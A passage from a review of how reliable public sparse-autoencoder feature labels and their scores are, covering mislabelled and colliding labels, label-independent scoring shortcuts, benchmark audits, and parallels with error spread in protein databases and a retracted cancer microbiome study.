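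But a new dictionary comes without labels or earlier results, so people will only make one if they suspect a gap in the public one. The refusal experiments suggest a way to check for such a gap. Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests before they looked for it in either dictionary. A researcher who can do the same for another concept, and then finds no good match among the public features, has reason to attribute the failure to the dictionary before concluding anything about the model.

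## How accurate are the public labels, and do their scores show it?

People usually find features in a public dictionary by searching the labels. A label can misdescribe the text that activates its feature. It can also be accurate but fit dozens of other features equally well, or describe the feature's inputs correctly but omit the feature's effect on the model's output. Many labels come with a score, but the usual scores measure only how well a label predicts where its feature is active, and even a high score is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

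### Labels that do not fit

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked some of Neuronpedia's labels by hand because they planned to train a model on them. They drew 200 features at random from one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, which has about 262,000 features and covers layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. For each feature, they judged whether the passages on which it was most active had a coherent pattern and, if so, whether the label described that pattern.

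| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |

For the 155 features without a pattern, the dictionary is probably more at fault than the model that wrote the labels. A language model asked to summarise unrelated passages will still write a label, and it can look like an ordinary one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dictionary for the open research model Pythia 6.9B. One feature's top passages include a note about a version of Java, a geometry text with unprintable characters, and a file-path command in Python. Its label begins "Various types of punctuation and grammatical elements that separate words or phrases".

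Some of the 155 may have a function that the check missed, because Meng and colleagues compared only the texts on which a feature was active. A feature that is active in very different contexts but always makes the same next word more likely would have counted as incoherent.

A sample of 200 features leaves moderate uncertainty. The 95 percent interval is about 8 to 17 percent for the share of features with both a pattern and an accurate label, and 71 to 83 percent for the share with no pattern. For the share of accurate labels among features with a pattern, estimated from 45 features, the interval is 37 to 65 percent. These intervals do not cover errors of judgement. Meng and colleagues do not report how many people judged the features or how often they agreed, and other people might be more generous about what counts as a pattern.

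This dictionary may also not be typical. After the hand check, Meng and colleagues used a language model to filter the labels of twelve Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. To pass, a label had to be specific and match at least seven of eight passages. The sizes of the training and test sets they could fill imply that between 14,000 and 26,000 labels passed at layer 31, or 5 to 10 percent of the dictionary. At layer 16 of the same model, at least 50,000 passed, or 19 percent. Layer 31 had the fewest passing labels of the four layers they used from this model, so the labels for the other three are probably better than the hand check suggests. Labels for low-numbered features, which Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka training prioritises, also passed more often, so someone who works mostly with those features will find better labels than a random sample would indicate.

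### Labels that fit too many features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines accurate labels that fail to identify their features. McCann reanalysed 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The researchers had used only 235 different labels. They gave the most common label, "plural nouns", to 101 features, and 593 features (82 percent) shared a label with at least one other.

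McCann measured the resulting loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the number of candidates in half. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, then someone who has read the label still has n candidates, and choosing among them takes another log₂ n bits. The average amount still missing is a sum over all the labels:

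H = Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n

The three most common labels contribute the most:

| Label | Features (n) | n / 722 | log₂ n | Bits missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 0.140 | 6.66 | 0.93 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 36 | 0.050 | 5.17 | 0.26 |
| "promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 0.035 | 4.64 | 0.16 |

A label that belongs to only one feature adds nothing to the sum, because log₂ 1 = 0, and 129 of the 235 labels belong to only one. The sum over all the labels is 2.85 bits, so the labels provide 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70 percent of the bits needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits equal a choice among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" accounts for a third of the missing bits.

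These figures do not carry over directly to Neuronpedia. Many of the hand-labelled features concern the same few points of grammar, which makes repeated labels more likely. The 101 "plural nouns" features also come from 18 different places in two models, so a user who searched a single dictionary would find only five or six of them on average. The data also contain a small discrepancy. McCann reports 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722. This difference would hardly change the percentages.

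The calculation understates the problem in other respects. It treats labels as the same only if they match word for word, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels. Larger dictionaries also need more informative labels, since identifying one feature out of 262,144 takes 18 bits, almost twice as many as in this sample. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as these, but did not test any. Machine-written labels can be longer and more varied, so they might have fewer exact matches and still fail to distinguish similar features.

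The people who wrote the labels sometimes knew more about a feature than its label includes. They added notes to 70 of the features, and some of the notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing or a particular position in the sentence. A database that keeps only the short label loses those distinctions.

### How the scores work

Label databases could warn users about poor ones by publishing a score for each label. In the three common scoring methods, a language model (the scorer) reads the label and some text, and software compares its answers with the feature's real activity. Suppose a feature has the label "days of the week".

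- Simulation: The scorer reads a passage such as "The shop closes on Tuesday" and predicts the feature's strength at every token. It should predict a high strength for "Tuesday" and zero for the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths over all tokens in all passages. A score of 1 means a perfect match up to scale, and 0 means no relationship.
- Detection: The scorer reads a mixture of passages, some on which the feature is active and some on which it isn't. For each one, it answers whether the passage contains anything that fits the label. The score depends on how many answers are right.
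- Fuzzing: The scorer reads a similar mixture, but software has marked some tokens in every passage. In the active passages, it marks the tokens on which the feature is strong, such as "Tuesday". In the inactive ones, it marks other tokens, such as "bread" in "The shop sells bread". The scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. A typical fuzzing run on Neuronpedia has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. A scorer that accepted every passage would be right 80 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

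None of these methods lowers a label's score for fitting other features. If two features are active on the same passages and both are labelled "plural nouns", they get the same detection score, which can be high. McCann proposes a discrimination score, in which the scorer must distinguish texts that activate one feature from texts that activate a similar one. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5 against another plural-noun feature. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score.

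### High scores without the label

A score is good evidence about a label only if the scorer could not do as well without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this on 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A simple rule that ignores the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the labels.

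Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked is nearly always right because of how the software prepares the passages. Neuronpedia cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is strongest, and the strongest token was the ninth in 91.3 percent of active passages. The fuzzing software then marks every token with at least 30 percent of the maximum strength, which always includes the strongest one. For inactive passages, it picks the positions with a random number generator but resets the generator to the same starting value each time, so the marks fall in the same places from passage to passage and almost never on the ninth token.

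The figure of 0.979 relies on marks that Chen reconstructed, because Neuronpedia stored the passages, the feature's strengths and the scorers' answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code, and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the inactive passages actually fell at random, the rule would wrongly accept about a fifth of those passages, because they have 3.6 marks on average among 17 tokens. Its balanced accuracy would then be 0.880, which is not clearly better than the scorers' 0.838 (p = 0.16).

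A rule based on the number of marks avoids this uncertainty, because Chen could work out the number without knowing the positions. Inactive passages have more marks than active ones, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9, and the rule scored 0.969.

Longer passages remove the shortcut based on token position, but not the one based on the number of marks. In 27 newer runs on 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, the passages had 127 tokens and the token with the strongest activation could be anywhere. A rule that checks the centre token, equivalent to the ninth-token rule, scored only 0.552. Using the number of marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of delphi, a widely used open library for labelling and scoring, has a different flaw. By default, it marks the same position in every inactive passage, and a rule that uses this scored 0.978. These shortcuts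 do not apply to SAEBench because it uses detection, which shows no marks.

Chen did not show that the language models had used the shortcuts. In a smaller set of 50 features, each scorer saw only 16 passages in which the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer. The scorers rejected all 5 passages where the feature was inactive and accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 where it was active, so they don't seem to have relied on that mark. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features for which counting marks also worked better.

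Chen also tested whether the shortcuts change which features rank highest. Chen had one commercial model simulate 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored passages, and again on fresh web text cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732. A test specified in advance found no evidence that the layout of the stored passages had reordered the features, though with one scorer and 49 features it could easily have missed a modest effect.

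When Chen swapped the labels between features, the average score on the fresh text dropped from 0.331 to 0.013. The real labels therefore do help to predict where these features are active, but a stored fuzzing score of 0.84 does not show by how much.

### High scores for untrained models

Even an accurate label with a deserved high score may describe something the model never learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and computed fuzzing scores.

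In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random vectors in place of words, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The method can therefore give low scores when there is nothing to describe.

The scores are probably high because a network with random weights still carries information about which word it received. Its dictionary contains many features for single words, such as one that is active on "papers", and these are easy to label. In the trained models, features in later layers were more often active on several words with something in common. An average score does not distinguish a dictionary full of single-word features from one with more abstract features.

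Some of the labels for random models were also plainly wrong. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or things with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues found that a label can score very well at predicting a feature's activity even when the feature plays no part in any computation the model learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models, but they recommend that researchers routinely run the same tests on a random version of the model.

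### What the benchmarks measure

Dictionary makers also average label scores over many features to compare dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped make SAEBench, audited its label score along with five other measures.

The label score is repeatable. Five runs of 1,000 features each on the same Gemma Scope dictionary averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that a difference of more than 0.016 between single runs on two dictionaries is unlikely to be noise. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested other measures on artificial data whose true features were known, but could not test label scores this way because the artificial features had no meaning in ordinary language.

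The label score was not much help in choosing between similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and compared them on 34 measures. The variants differed by more than the random variation in training on only seven of these measures, and the label score was not one of them.

Another of Chanin's tests shows that the label score doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that every feature was active on the same tokens but added another feature's direction. The label score stayed at 0.790, while the score on a test of whether features can change one fact about an entity without changing others fell from 0.697 to 0.290. After the shuffle, a feature labeled "French text" would still be active on French text and get the same label score, but increasing its activation might make the model write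 about something else.

The same experiment included a dictionary with random weights and matching sparsity, which got a label score of 0.694. A good dictionary's score was within 0.1 of that, so even a useless dictionary can get a score that looks respectable.

Two other measures in SAEBench did worse in the audit. Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal both test whether suppressing a few features removes one concept and leaves others alone. With 500 features suppressed, scores on both fell as Chanin trained the dictionaries for longer. At its standard setting, Spurious Correlation Removal also ranked a perfect artificial dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure, averaged over 113 datasets, tests whether a handful of features is enough to classify text, but its scores still did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

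### Better labels

Stronger language models write better labels, at least for describing the text that activates a feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, with labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same features. It used an input score, which measures how well a label describes the text that activates a feature, and an output score, which measures how well it describes the feature's effect on what the model writes. The table gives both scores, out of 100, for two layers of each model.

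| Model and layer | Input, default | Input, GPT-5 | Output, default | Output, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier results | 62.7 | 77.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second set | 70.3 | 86.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier results | 49.0 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second set | 56.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, earlier results | 67.3 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
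| Gemma 2 27B, second set | 38.3 | 46.7 | 33.0 | 40.0 |

Claude's labels did about as well as GPT-5's. Across both models, input scores rose by 4 to 21 points, while output scores changed by −2 to +7 points. A stronger model can find a subtler pattern in the activating passages, but those passages contain little direct evidence of how the feature affects the output. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so labels from current models may well be better.

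Testing a label before publishing it also helps. He and colleagues trained a model to propose several labels for a feature, had another model write text to fit each one, and measured how strongly the text activated the feature. They then trained the first model to prefer the labels that had worked. One Gemma feature had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". Text about HTML, written to fit that label, did not activate the feature. The trained model's label mentioned the Dart programming language, and text written to fit it activated the feature more strongly than any of the recorded passages.

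*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested labels in a similar way but without training a new model. GPT-5 proposed four explanations for each feature, wrote text to test them, and revised the explanations after seeing the feature's actual activity. GPT-5 also wrote the comparison labels, in a single attempt from the same top passages, so any difference came from the procedure. In the most improved case, layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the share of newly written texts that activated the feature rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Accuracy at predicting activity on existing text rose less, from 0.52 to 0.68.

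Han and colleagues give an example of a plausible label that is too broad. A feature of Qwen3 4B had a label about English negative contractions with "n't". In their tests, the feature responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't".

Both methods select labels by whether new text activates the feature, and then score well on tests of the same ability, so some of the improvement is unsurprising. Han and colleagues also used only ten features per layer. But the labels improved on other measures too, and the "can't" example is convincing without a benchmark.

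Better labelling can fix only some of the problems with existing dictionaries. In the hand check of 200 features, a perfect labeller could have corrected the 22 inaccurate labels, raising the share of accurately labelled features from 11.5 to 22.5 percent. The 155 features without a clear pattern would need a different dictionary, or descriptions that list several unrelated patterns. Replacing old labels also creates a problem for papers that already cite them.

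### What a label can be used for

Labels are useful for finding candidates. Nobody can read the top passages of 262,000 features, and a search for "deception" that returns 30 features is a good start even if most of them are irrelevant. An empty search result is weak evidence that no such feature exists, because about half the coherent features in the hand check had inaccurate labels. A more reliable method is to run texts that contain the concept through the model and see which features activate.

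Once a researcher has a candidate feature, the evidence they need depends on what they want to claim. To claim that the feature detects deception, they should test it on new examples of deception and on similar text without any, such as honest mistakes and fiction. To call it the model's deception feature, they also need to compare it with other features that are active on the same texts. To claim that the model uses the feature when it deceives, they have to change the feature's strength and measure what happens to the output, because the label and its score don't provide that evidence.

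Labeling errors also affect counts based on labels. If a researcher searches a dictionary's labels and reports that 5 percent of its features concern computer code, that figure includes features wrongly labeled as code and omits code features labeled as something else. The researcher could estimate both kinds of error by checking random samples of the matching and non-matching features by hand.

Scores are most useful for comparing several labels for the same feature, using the same scorer and passages. To interpret a score of 0.84, a researcher can replace the label with labels from other features and run the scorer again. If those score nearly as high, the 0.84 is little evidence that the original label is accurate.

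## How do errors spread through a shared resource?

A wrong label does the most harm when other people build on it. Errors in public feature labels have had little time to spread, but the longer history of protein databases shows several ways one error can lead to many more.

### Annotation transfer

A protein's sequence is the order of the amino acids that make it up. Machines read new sequences much faster than laboratories can find out what the proteins do, so most database entries get their descriptions by annotation transfer. Software finds a known protein with a similar sequence and copies its description to the new one. This often works, because proteins with similar sequences usually share an ancestor and often keep its function. In *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications*, Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues (2005) name two ways annotation transfer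 can fail: the similar protein may have a different function, or its own description may already be wrong.

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured how often the resulting descriptions are wrong. They chose 37 families of enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Laboratory work had already established what each family does and which amino acids it needs. The researchers collected 7,255 entries described as members of these families from four databases. Software writes most of the descriptions in two of them, GenBank's NR collection and TrEMBL. KEGG arranges proteins into metabolic pathways, and curators check the entries in Swiss-Prot by hand.

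Each entry had to pass four tests. Its sequence had to match the general pattern of its superfamily (a group of related families), match the pattern of its own family, contain the amino acids that the reaction requires, and score above a similarity threshold set for that family. An entry that failed any test counted as wrong. The tests seem reliable. When laboratories later characterised 27 of these proteins, the results agreed with the tests for 26.

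Error rates varied widely between superfamilies, as these three examples show:

| Superfamily | NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |

In the worst superfamily, the average error rate was over 60 percent. Swiss-Prot had rates at or near zero for four of the six superfamilies, although a few individual families had high error rates even there. Rates also varied within a superfamily. In NR, one family in the enolase superfamily had no errors, while 90 percent of the entries labeled as mandelate racemase, another enzyme in that superfamily, were wrong.

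Eighty-five percent of the errors in NR were descriptions more specific than the evidence allowed. The sequence typically belonged to the right superfamily, but the description named one particular reaction.

Errors became more common over time and usually went uncorrected. Almost none of the entries that researchers submitted to NR for these families in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40 percent of those from 2005. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a sample of 111 wrong entries, 107 still had the same description, three had a corrected one, and one had none.

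Schnoes and colleagues picked superfamilies in which closely related enzymes catalyse different reactions. Similarity is an unusually poor guide to function in these superfamilies, so these rates do not apply to proteins in general.

### Traces of copying

A rising error rate can have causes other than copying. Entries in NR rarely record where a description came from, so Schnoes and colleagues had to look for indirect signs of copying. One entry was named mandelate racemase although its sequence fitted a different enzyme, and eleven very similar entries had the same wrong name. More generally, when a protein was misnamed in the early years, similar proteins with the same wrong name often appeared later. Copying would explain this, but so would software that made the same mistake on each similar sequence independently.

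A repeated spelling mistake is harder to explain without copying. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries whose descriptions misspell "putative" as "Putaitve". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar sequences, as one would expect if software had copied descriptions between similar sequences. But six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so some of the misspellings may come from one mistyped template in that project.

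Promponas and colleagues also traced how one error spread over time. In May 2010 an entry appeared for a fungal protein that seemed to join Nup75, which forms part of the pores in a cell's nucleus, to an unrelated enzyme called aconitase. They found no evidence that the joined protein exists, and they attribute it to a mistake in assembling the genome from short fragments. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four more entries appeared for Nup75 proteins in other fungi, all described as aconitase although none resembles it. Software probably matched each new protein to the Nup75 part of the faulty entry, then copied the name of the aconitase part.

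### How errors build up

A simple model shows how much damage repeated copying can do. Let *a* be the share of original descriptions that are right, and let *v* be the chance that a copy is valid, meaning that the two proteins really do have the same function. If nobody checks or corrects anything along the way, the share that is still right after *k* copies is

A = a × vᵏ

Levy and colleagues gave each of 28,088 enzymes the classification of the most similar other enzyme in the set, and 126 of the results (0.45 percent) were wrong. This gives an estimate of 0.9955 for *v*. The conditions were favourable, because every function in the set had at least ten known examples and the test treated the existing classifications as correct. The table starts with 98 percent of descriptions correct and compares this estimate of *v* with two lower values.

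| Chance that a copy is valid | After 1 copy | After 5 copies | After 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9955 | 97.6% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.1% | 75.8% | 58.7% |
| 0.90 | 88.2% | 57.9% | 34.2% |

With easy proteins, even ten copies introduce few errors. With *v* at 0.95, ten copies leave about 41 percent of the descriptions wrong, close to the share Schnoes and colleagues found among the entries from 2005. That match could be a coincidence, because nobody knows how many rounds of copying produced those entries.

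The model gives only an average, so it doesn't show how errors cluster. If a mistake happens early in a family, most of the family may inherit it, while a neighbouring family is unaffected. That would produce a spread in error rates like the one Schnoes and colleagues saw within one superfamily, from 0 to 90 percent.

It also fixes the number of copies in advance. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2002), in *Modeling the percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences*, instead modelled a database that grows as new sequences are added with descriptions copied from existing ones. The chains of copies lengthen as the database grows, and Gilks and colleagues concluded that its quality steadily declines.

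A stripped-down version of that idea is easy to work out. Suppose each new entry copies its description from an existing entry chosen at random. When the database has grown to *g* times its original size, the average entry is ln *g* copies away from an original, and the share that is right is

A = a × g^−(1 − v)

With *a* at 0.98 and *v* at 0.95, if the resource grows a thousandfold, the average entry is about seven copies from an original and accuracy falls to 69 percent. If one in ten new entries came from an experiment as reliable as the originals, accuracy would be about 79 percent. Accuracy therefore depends on the amount of fresh evidence as well as the quality of each copy. In protein databases, the share of entries with experimental evidence has shrunk as sequencing has become cheaper.

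Errors that have spread are harder to correct than to introduce. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, point out that a correction may have to reach many records in several databases at the same time. Those records often don't show which entry their description came from, so a curator who fixes the source has no list of the copies.

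### Errors that recur without copying

One faulty tool can produce the same error in many places even if nobody copies anyone else's result. Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber studied this in Pfam, a public library of statistical models (*More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, 2010). Each model describes a domain, a part of a protein that folds on its own. Laboratories run the models on new sequences to guess what the proteins do.

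Many proteins contain a water-repelling stretch that anchors them in a membrane or directs them out of the cell. These stretches look alike because they do the same physical job, so their similarity is weak evidence of shared ancestry. But Wong and colleagues found them inside 1,214 of the 10,340 models in one Pfam release. Such a model can match an unrelated protein on the water-repelling stretch alone. In one case, a protein from a common mould appeared to be related to a group of bacterial proteins, although they shared only the signal that sends a protein out of the cell.

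Wong and colleagues closely examined a set of models and estimated that at least 2.1 to 13.6 percent of the models' matches listed in a large protein database were unjustified. Two laboratories that used the same faulty model would separately make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation. But this kind of error has a single source, so once the maintainers repair the model, everyone can run it again.

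### The cancer microbiome

A case from cancer research involved a contaminated reference, a faulty calculation and the reuse of the results. In 2020 Poore, Kopylova and colleagues published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* in *Nature*. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from thousands of tumours. The data consist of short fragments of sequence called reads, most of which come from the patient, though a few might come from microbes in the tumour. The team removed the reads that matched the human reference genome, compared the rest with a large collection of microbial genomes, and counted the matches for each kind of microbe. They then adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories and trained classifiers on the adjusted data. The classifiers distinguished types of cancer very accurately, which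 raised hopes of diagnosing cancer from microbial DNA in a blood sample.

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data and found two errors. The first was in the reference collection, where many draft microbial genomes contained stretches of human DNA that got in during sequencing. Some human reads had slipped past the first filter, and the software counted them as bacteria because they matched these stretches. When the team removed human reads more strictly and used cleaner microbial genomes, most of the supposed bacteria disappeared.

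The second error was in the adjustment, or normalisation, of the counts. It gave tumours of the same type similar values even where the original counts were zero. In a made-up example, a virus has no reads in any sample, but after the adjustment every kidney tumour has a value of 3.1 and every breast tumour a value of 3.4. A classifier can then use those values to tell the two cancers apart perfectly. Testing the classifier on tumours it has not seen doesn't reveal the problem, because the adjustment changed their values in the same way.

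Members of the original team disputed the criticism and published a new analysis in which they still found differences between cancers. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024.

By then other researchers had used the team's adjusted tables, which were public. Hermida and colleagues (2022), for example, used the microbial counts to predict patients' survival and response to drugs, and Gihawi and colleagues pointed to other published studies that relied on the same data. Retracting the paper did not change those studies, and their readers may not know that the studies depend on it.

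Goudey and colleagues had listed this kind of contamination among the known problems of sequence databases the year before the reanalysis, and noted that contaminated or mislabelled sequences had already led researchers to identify the wrong pathogens. This case was serious because the classifiers' high accuracy looked like strong evidence that the data were sound.

### Labels as training data and as the right answer

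Interpretability researchers now use public labels to train models and to test them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did both in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe features from Llama Scope's dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, using the labels on Neuronpedia as target descriptions. The model receives a feature's direction in place of a word, along with a question about what activates the feature, and writes a description.

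Li and colleagues held back 1,550 features for the test. Another language model compared each new description with the Neuronpedia label, which Li and colleagues call the "gold" label, and rated the similarity from 0 to 1. The best trained model averaged 0.77. Li and colleagues then manually examined 100 of the descriptions rated zero.

| Main reason for the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor original label | 43.5% |
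| Real error by the trained model | about 27% |
| Feature active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| Mistake by the rating model | 11% |

One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its Neuronpedia label was about "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained model correctly described the feature as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts, but scored zero.

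The 43.5 percent figure shows that errors in public labels have reached a published evaluation and made correct answers count as failures. It is not the error rate of Neuronpedia's labels as a whole, because it covers only cases where the label did not match a good model's description at all. Such a mismatch is a sign that one of the two is wrong, so these cases will include an unusually high share of bad labels.

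Such errors can also make a worse model rank higher. Suppose one reference label in five is wrong. A model that always describes features correctly will agree with 80 percent of the references. A second model that is right wherever the reference is right, but has learned to reproduce half of the mistakes, will agree with 90 percent.

It is less clear whether trained models learn the mistakes. Li and colleagues also measured how well each description predicts where its feature is active. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3, and the descriptions from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on other labels of the same kind, did no worse, at 45.1. This is probably because scattered mistakes have no pattern to learn, so training on many labels averages them out. A systematic bias, such as a preference for vague phrases about technical terms, would not average out. The comparison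 is also not fully independent, because the model that made the predictions had learned from Neuronpedia labels too.

He and colleagues also began by training their model on Neuronpedia's default labels as ground truth, but they then corrected for this by training it to prefer labels that activate the feature. To test the labels, they had another model write texts from them. At the two layers they tested in Gemma 2 9B, 21 and 28 percent of the texts written from default labels activated the feature, compared with 46 and 55 percent of those written from the trained model's labels. A model can therefore start from poor labels and still improve on them, provided that its final training signal comes from something other than labels.

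Before training their model, Meng and colleagues tried to remove the errors with the language-model filter they had adopted after checking 200 features. When they looked at 50 of the surviving labels themselves, most seemed right. They still warn that the model may inherit errors and that nobody should treat its descriptions as verified without independent checks.

The test features also had to pass the filter, so the results describe features that are easy to label. The best configuration agreed with 52 percent of the references in a test set drawn from across the dictionary, and with 81 percent in a set of low-numbered features that had passed a stricter filter. Neither figure applies to the many features that failed. The filter also protects only the study that uses it, because the rejected labels remain on the public site and the next group has to find them again.

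A more cautious approach is to use public labels only as a second opinion. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, generates its own labels from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, then compares them with Neuronpedia's descriptions without treating those descriptions as ground truth. The two labels are not fully independent, however, because the passages can also come from Neuronpedia.

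### Shared code and stored examples

Researchers take more than labels from a database. Han and colleagues got their example passages and the activation values they treated as ground truth from Neuronpedia. Their comparison with Neuronpedia's method used the same data for both methods, so it could not have revealed an error in the stored values.

Chen found that a small change in setup can almost completely change the values a dictionary produces. Language models usually process a text with a special marker at the start. When Chen recomputed the activity of GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia's stored passages, the median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it. Without the marker, the first real word takes over its role and produces extremely large activations, which account for most of the features' total activity. Someone who downloads the dictionary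 without knowing to include the marker will be studying something quite different, and the software won't warn them.

Errors can also spread through copied code. Neuronpedia scores its labels with a fork, a separately maintained copy, of an older library that later became delphi. Chen's finding that a rule can score well without using the labels applies to both. In the version of delphi that Chen tested, the code reset the random number generator, so 10 of the 50 passages used to test each label were also among those shown to the model that wrote it. A code change had also reversed the effect of a setting named for centring passages on the strongest token.

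Fixing delphi does not automatically fix Neuronpedia's fork or anyone else's. It also doesn't correct the scores and passages already in storage, and later work that uses them can inherit their flaws. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored passages for 360 GPT-2 features to predict which tokens activate a feature. On passages for new features, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activity. A version trained without any labels still reached 0.438, so most of the model's accuracy came from the passages themselves, probably in part because the strongest token is nearly always in the middle. On ordinary web text cut at random points, the full model's correlation fell to 0.193, though some of that drop has other causes, since the new passages were longer and had a different mix of active and inactive examples.

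### Spread that nobody has shown

Evidence supports the routes described so far. Labels have entered training sets and evaluations, and code derived from flawed scoring code is in current use. Other routes are plausible but lack a documented case.

The most obvious way errors spread is through quotation. One paper mentions a feature by its label, a second paper cites the first, and readers come to accept the label as fact without checking it. This happens in biology, where Percudani and colleagues (2013) described how errors about one group of enzymes had spread between databases and papers in both directions. Interpretability researchers often quote labels, but no one seems to have traced a wrong label from one paper to another. This would be possible when authors give a feature's number and dictionary, which together identify it exactly.

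A second possibility is a feedback loop. Models trained on public labels can describe features with far fewer resources than the usual method, so database maintainers have a reason to publish their output. If they did, later models would train on labels that earlier models had generated, and the number of copies in the formula would grow. No paper on the trained models described above reports that their output was fed back in this way.

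The loop would be new because language models currently write most public labels from the passages that activate a feature, without looking at the labels of similar features. Copying labels between similar entries did most to spread errors through protein databases. Without that copying, *k* in the formula is zero, so a wrong label for one feature does not make its neighbour's label wrong, and a database with 60 million features need not be less accurate than one with 60,000.

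Copying labels between similar features would probably work badly. Li and colleagues tried it as a baseline, giving each new feature the label of the known feature whose direction was most similar. The copied labels had an average similarity to the real ones of 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B. These scores are far below the 99.55 percent that Levy and colleagues got by copying between enzymes, though they give partial credit and so can't be compared directly with a share of correct copies. A common ancestor explains why similar proteins do the same thing, but features have no such history. Meng and colleagues found pairs of features with nearly identical descriptions, such as "lessons learned" and "lessons", whose directions were almost at right angles. Anyone carrying labels over from one dictionary to another, or from an old version to a new one, should first measure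 how often this works.

Labels generated from scratch can still share errors, because much of Neuronpedia relies on the same few labelling models, similar prompts and only the passages that activate each feature most strongly. If a labelling model tends to describe any mixed set of passages as "technical terms", it will do so for thousands of features, much as a faulty Pfam model produces the same false match in every laboratory. A second label from the same model would then agree with the first without adding any evidence. These errors are easier to remove from the database than copied ones, because the maintainers can relabel every feature with a better method in one pass. Relabelling would not correct models already trained on the old labels, or papers that quote them.

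## What does a citation of a feature refer to after an artifact is revised?

A citation such as "feature 454 in the layer 20 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B" is less exact than it looks, because what a reader finds depends on the model, the dictionary file, the software that loads it and the label. Different people maintain these, and any of them can change after a paper comes out.

### What a citation has to fix

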